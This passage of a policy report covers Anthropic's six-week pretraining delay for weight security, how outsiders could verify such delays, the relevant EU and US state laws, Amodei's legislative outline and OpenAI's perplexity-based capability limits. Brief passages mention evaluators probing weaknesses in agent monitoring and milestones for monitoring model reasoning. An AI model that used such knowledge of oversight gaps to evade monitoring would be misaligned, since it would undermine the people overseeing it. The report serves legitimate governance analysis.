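| 6 months | 23% | 50% |
| 12 months | 12% | 25% |

A six-week delay would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of a lead of a few months over an American rival, and less than a quarter of a lead over Chinese developers if that lead is at least six months.

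These shares assume that Anthropic makes no progress for six weeks while everyone else moves at full speed, and both assumptions are false. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out that the delay applies to the next model's pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development. Researchers can keep running smaller experiments and use anything they learn before January in the larger run.

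If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result to a third over a year, they would reduce it by about 12% over six weeks, and a 90-day run would take 79 days. Anthropic would recover 11 of the 42 days it lost. This probably overestimates the recovery, since the company has moved some of the people who find such methods to other work.

OpenAI has slowed down as well, pausing RL training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and stopping most work on its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. The two pauses total 25 days, although OpenAI held some other runs for longer. RogerDearnaley thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI has changed very little, though it may have lost ground to Google.

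The pace of research pushes the estimate the other way. METR, which examined Anthropic from inside in late summer and autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals 12 weeks at the old pace. Tech Trenches reports METR's range as 1.3 to three times, or about eight to 18 weeks. The faster pace means Anthropic loses more capability during a delay, but it changes the company's position relative to its rivals only if they have not sped up by as much.

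The delay should not waste much computing power, because Anthropic can use the chips for RL training or for customers in the meantime. It has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion over the coming years, "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. In the summer it had struggled to find enough computing power for its customers, so the spare chips are probably useful.

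Customers have noticed nothing so far, since Anthropic's current models remain on sale, as Rojas reported, and the company kept launching new ones that autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Any lost sales will come later. Anthropic told investors that frontier training runs can take weeks or months. If a run starting on 1 January takes 90 days, and the model then takes 105 days to go from first internal use to general release, as Mythos did, it would be released in mid-July 2027. Without the six-week delay, it would have been released in early June. Any RL training between the run and first internal use would push both dates back.

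Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had been up about 7% in the morning, when the delay became news. Tech Trenches noted that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The rise therefore shows little about what investors thought of the delay, though they clearly did not panic.

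Tech Trenches also compared the delay unfavourably with the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos, and thought the newer delay was getting far more attention than it deserved. That is fair on length alone. But Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos throughout, whereas they will have to wait for the next model, so each week of this delay probably sets Anthropic back more than a week of the earlier one.

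Amodei's strategy limits how long he would be willing to wait. In the essay he again rejected a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to set an example that pushes other companies to be more careful, and he thinks this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. By that reasoning, a short delay sets an example, but one long enough to lose the lead weakens the company's influence. A six-week delay easily fits this strategy, but a 13-week delay might not.

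But Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". On 3 December, Rojas still gave January as the start date.

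## Whether outsiders can check a delay or a law can require one

If Anthropic starts its postponed training run in January 2027, the public will probably know only because Anthropic announces it. The public also has only the companies' word for the decision to postpone it, and for OpenAI's holds in August and September. Tech Trenches made the fullest case for doubting Anthropic's announcement. With an addition from a comment under StanislavKrym's post, the argument has three premises:

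1. Anthropic never published the original start date, so nobody can compare the new one with it.
2. Anthropic alone judges when its security is good enough, so it can end the delay whenever it likes.
3. Developers have gaps between pretraining runs anyway, and can call one of them a delay.

If all three are true, outsiders can't tell a real delay from an invented one, but that doesn't show that Anthropic invented this one.

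Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the original November date, so it can't have been an excuse for a run that was already late. Anthropic could still have planned the gap earlier and relabelled it as a delay. The decision in January will depend on Anthropic's own judgement, since it has not published what would satisfy it.

The third premise is a guess. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security suggests the work is real, but a company might also lend people to other teams during a gap between training runs. Watching the data centres would not show whether the premise is true either, because the chips keep running other jobs.

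In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI development and said that developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic has not yet given outsiders a credible way to confirm its own delay.

### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

The prospectus is the best reason to believe Anthropic. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over an untrue statement of a material fact in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and a wilful falsehood is a crime.

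This protects only Anthropic's statement to investors that it had chosen to delay a run for more than a month to guard against theft. A court would not assess whether the security work was effective. It would also struggle with a half-truth, such as a statement that Anthropic postponed a run for security when the run could not have started in November anyway. OpenAI announced its August and September holds in blog posts, press briefings and a post on X, which do not carry the same strict liability.

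The other common reply is that somebody would blow the whistle. Another commenter, Afterimage, argued that Amodei would not fake a pause now because he would lose trust for a very minor gain. Both points are strong against a wholly invented delay, since many employees would know the planned date. They are weaker against a relabelled gap, because most staff would see a date move but have no way of knowing the real reason.

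California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A false claim about a security delay might well count. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs may not qualify.

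### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a more direct check, in which developers would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI #197*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI has since announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In his response to Amodei's second essay, he wrote that the companies were doing good things but not giving the full access they had promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

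Amodei wants evaluators to judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described, which could include the security of model weights. Evaluators' published reviews so far have covered other subjects. METR's work at Anthropic measured how fast the company's models were improving, and its earlier pilot at OpenAI, with Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in the monitoring of agents.

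No evaluator has publicly confirmed a delay at either company. METR was still inside Anthropic on 26 October, when the prospectus disclosed the postponed run, so it may have been there when the company made the decision. An evaluator in that position could settle most of the dispute by confirming when the company had planned to start the run and which security work had to be finished first. Publishing the planned date would reveal no technical secrets, and the evaluator could check the list of unfinished work without publishing it.

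### What the law requires

Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays were voluntary. The table lists the main instruments that might require a developer to hold back a model when its security is inadequate.

| Instrument | What it asks for on security | Whether a developer must stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the market; its power over training is doubtful |
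| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | A stated goal naming the thieves to stop, and measures that meet it | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
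| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No, the accord is voluntary |

None of these sets a level of weight security below which a developer may not train a model.

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a direct duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect them adequately, and the Act's preamble mentions model theft. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this category. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it could more easily keep a model off the market for weak security than stop a training run.

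The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks, including those from theft, acceptable. They must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A signatory that found its defences too weak for a model in training would have to fix them before continuing.

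The signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and is the first to apply them, though it has to show its framework to the EU's AI Office. It can phase in security measures as the model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from these measures if a more capable one is already free to download, which is similar to the clauses about careless rivals in the companies' own policies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

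California law relies on the developer's own promises. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that wrote an unconditional pause into its framework would be legally bound to pause, but it could later remove the pause if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

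This gives a company a reason to promise less in its compliance document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. A court would look first at the compliance document, so a promise that appears only in the better-known policy may not be enforceable under SB 53.

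SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft under that category when it happens.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban covered only deployment, so it would not have delayed a training run. Amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

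California lawmakers had already tried in 2024 to require security before training. Their bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to have reasonable protection against theft and misuse before they began training, including against skilled, persistent attackers, who often work for states. A developer without that protection would have had to wait, as Anthropic has now chosen to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

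Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord, but it has no legal force. The American government can still stop a model by other means, as it did in June when export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. No published standard had specified in advance which safeguards would be enough.

### Amodei's five principles

In September, besides the evaluators, Amodei had asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei turned part of this into an outline for American legislation on 30 November. His reason for wanting a law was that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The outline applies to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts:

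- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** They would work inside companies much as bank supervisors do, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.
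- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help to build later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** The law would either cap the computing power spent on making models more capable, or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei prefers the thresholds and would let an agency set them.

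The assessments and the thresholds bear most directly on weight security. The assessments would make a company examine its security before pretraining, when a delay does the most good, and the thresholds could require that delay. The law's strictness would depend on the thresholds, which don't exist yet.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit under which, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic decides for itself which work falls into which category, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking those decisions or publishing a log.

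Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve, using a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that the waiting periods applied to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he called generous.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
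|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low and says the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

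The ranking changes if the aim is to prevent theft, because a waiting period starts only after training has produced weights to steal.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on shared limits, based on one common metric and other measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that this metric should be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each correct next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The result is the log-perplexity, and a lower score is better.

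OpenAI published its own scores, measured on internal company code. The middle column below converts them into the geometric average of the probabilities a model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
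| 0.76 | 47% | A model began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not reached; OpenAI expects new abilities but can't say which |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying within the limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also wants further limits after the first.

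Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a limit on it could stop a run before the model is finished. They usually test hacking ability later. But perplexity doesn't capture abilities a model gains after pretraining. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score, would have allowed nearly all the progress between them, which came mostly from RL and reasoning.

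The scores are also hard to compare between companies because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki acknowledged most of these weaknesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported similar doubts from Microsoft's AI chief and noted that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported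 OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement does not explain where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's outline roughly answers the last two questions. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model, so a company with excellent monitoring but poorly guarded weights might be free to continue.

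### What the critics say

Some critics fear that Amodei's rules would protect the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating developers with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei gave no thought to controlling the officials who could shut a model down. Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it listed, can easily pay for testing, evaluators and a waiting period, but a newcomer has to pay the same with far less money.

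The objection is strongest for weight security, because isolated clusters and protection against state-backed thieves are expensive no matter how many customers a company has. It is weaker for the speed limit. A law that copied Anthropic's rule would restrict only models that advance the frontier, so a newcomer that was still catching up could use its best model immediately. A company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford evaluators too.

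The economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public. In October, however, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching privately in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules.

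Amodei's November outline is much stricter than the leaked draft, and he now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That matters more as states add their own laws, which Illinois has done with SB 315. Anthropic had promised to revise the draft's language on state law soon after the leak, so its position may really have changed. The bill it supports in the new Congress will be better evidence than either document.

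Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. He doubts a year or two is long enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and he would cap the computing power used for AI research instead of relying on thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

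thezvi supports most of the outline but asks how it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. He could not see how to write a rule for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The problem is the same for a delay, since a law that asks only for a document can't establish whether anyone waited.

The usual objection to a compulsory slowdown is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people assume, because Chinese developers partly depend on following American ones. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Holding back releases would probably preserve the American lead, while restricting computing power or methods would reduce it. A pretraining delay is closer to a restriction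 on computing power or methods.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that American AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January. They may pass a bill, but President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto it.
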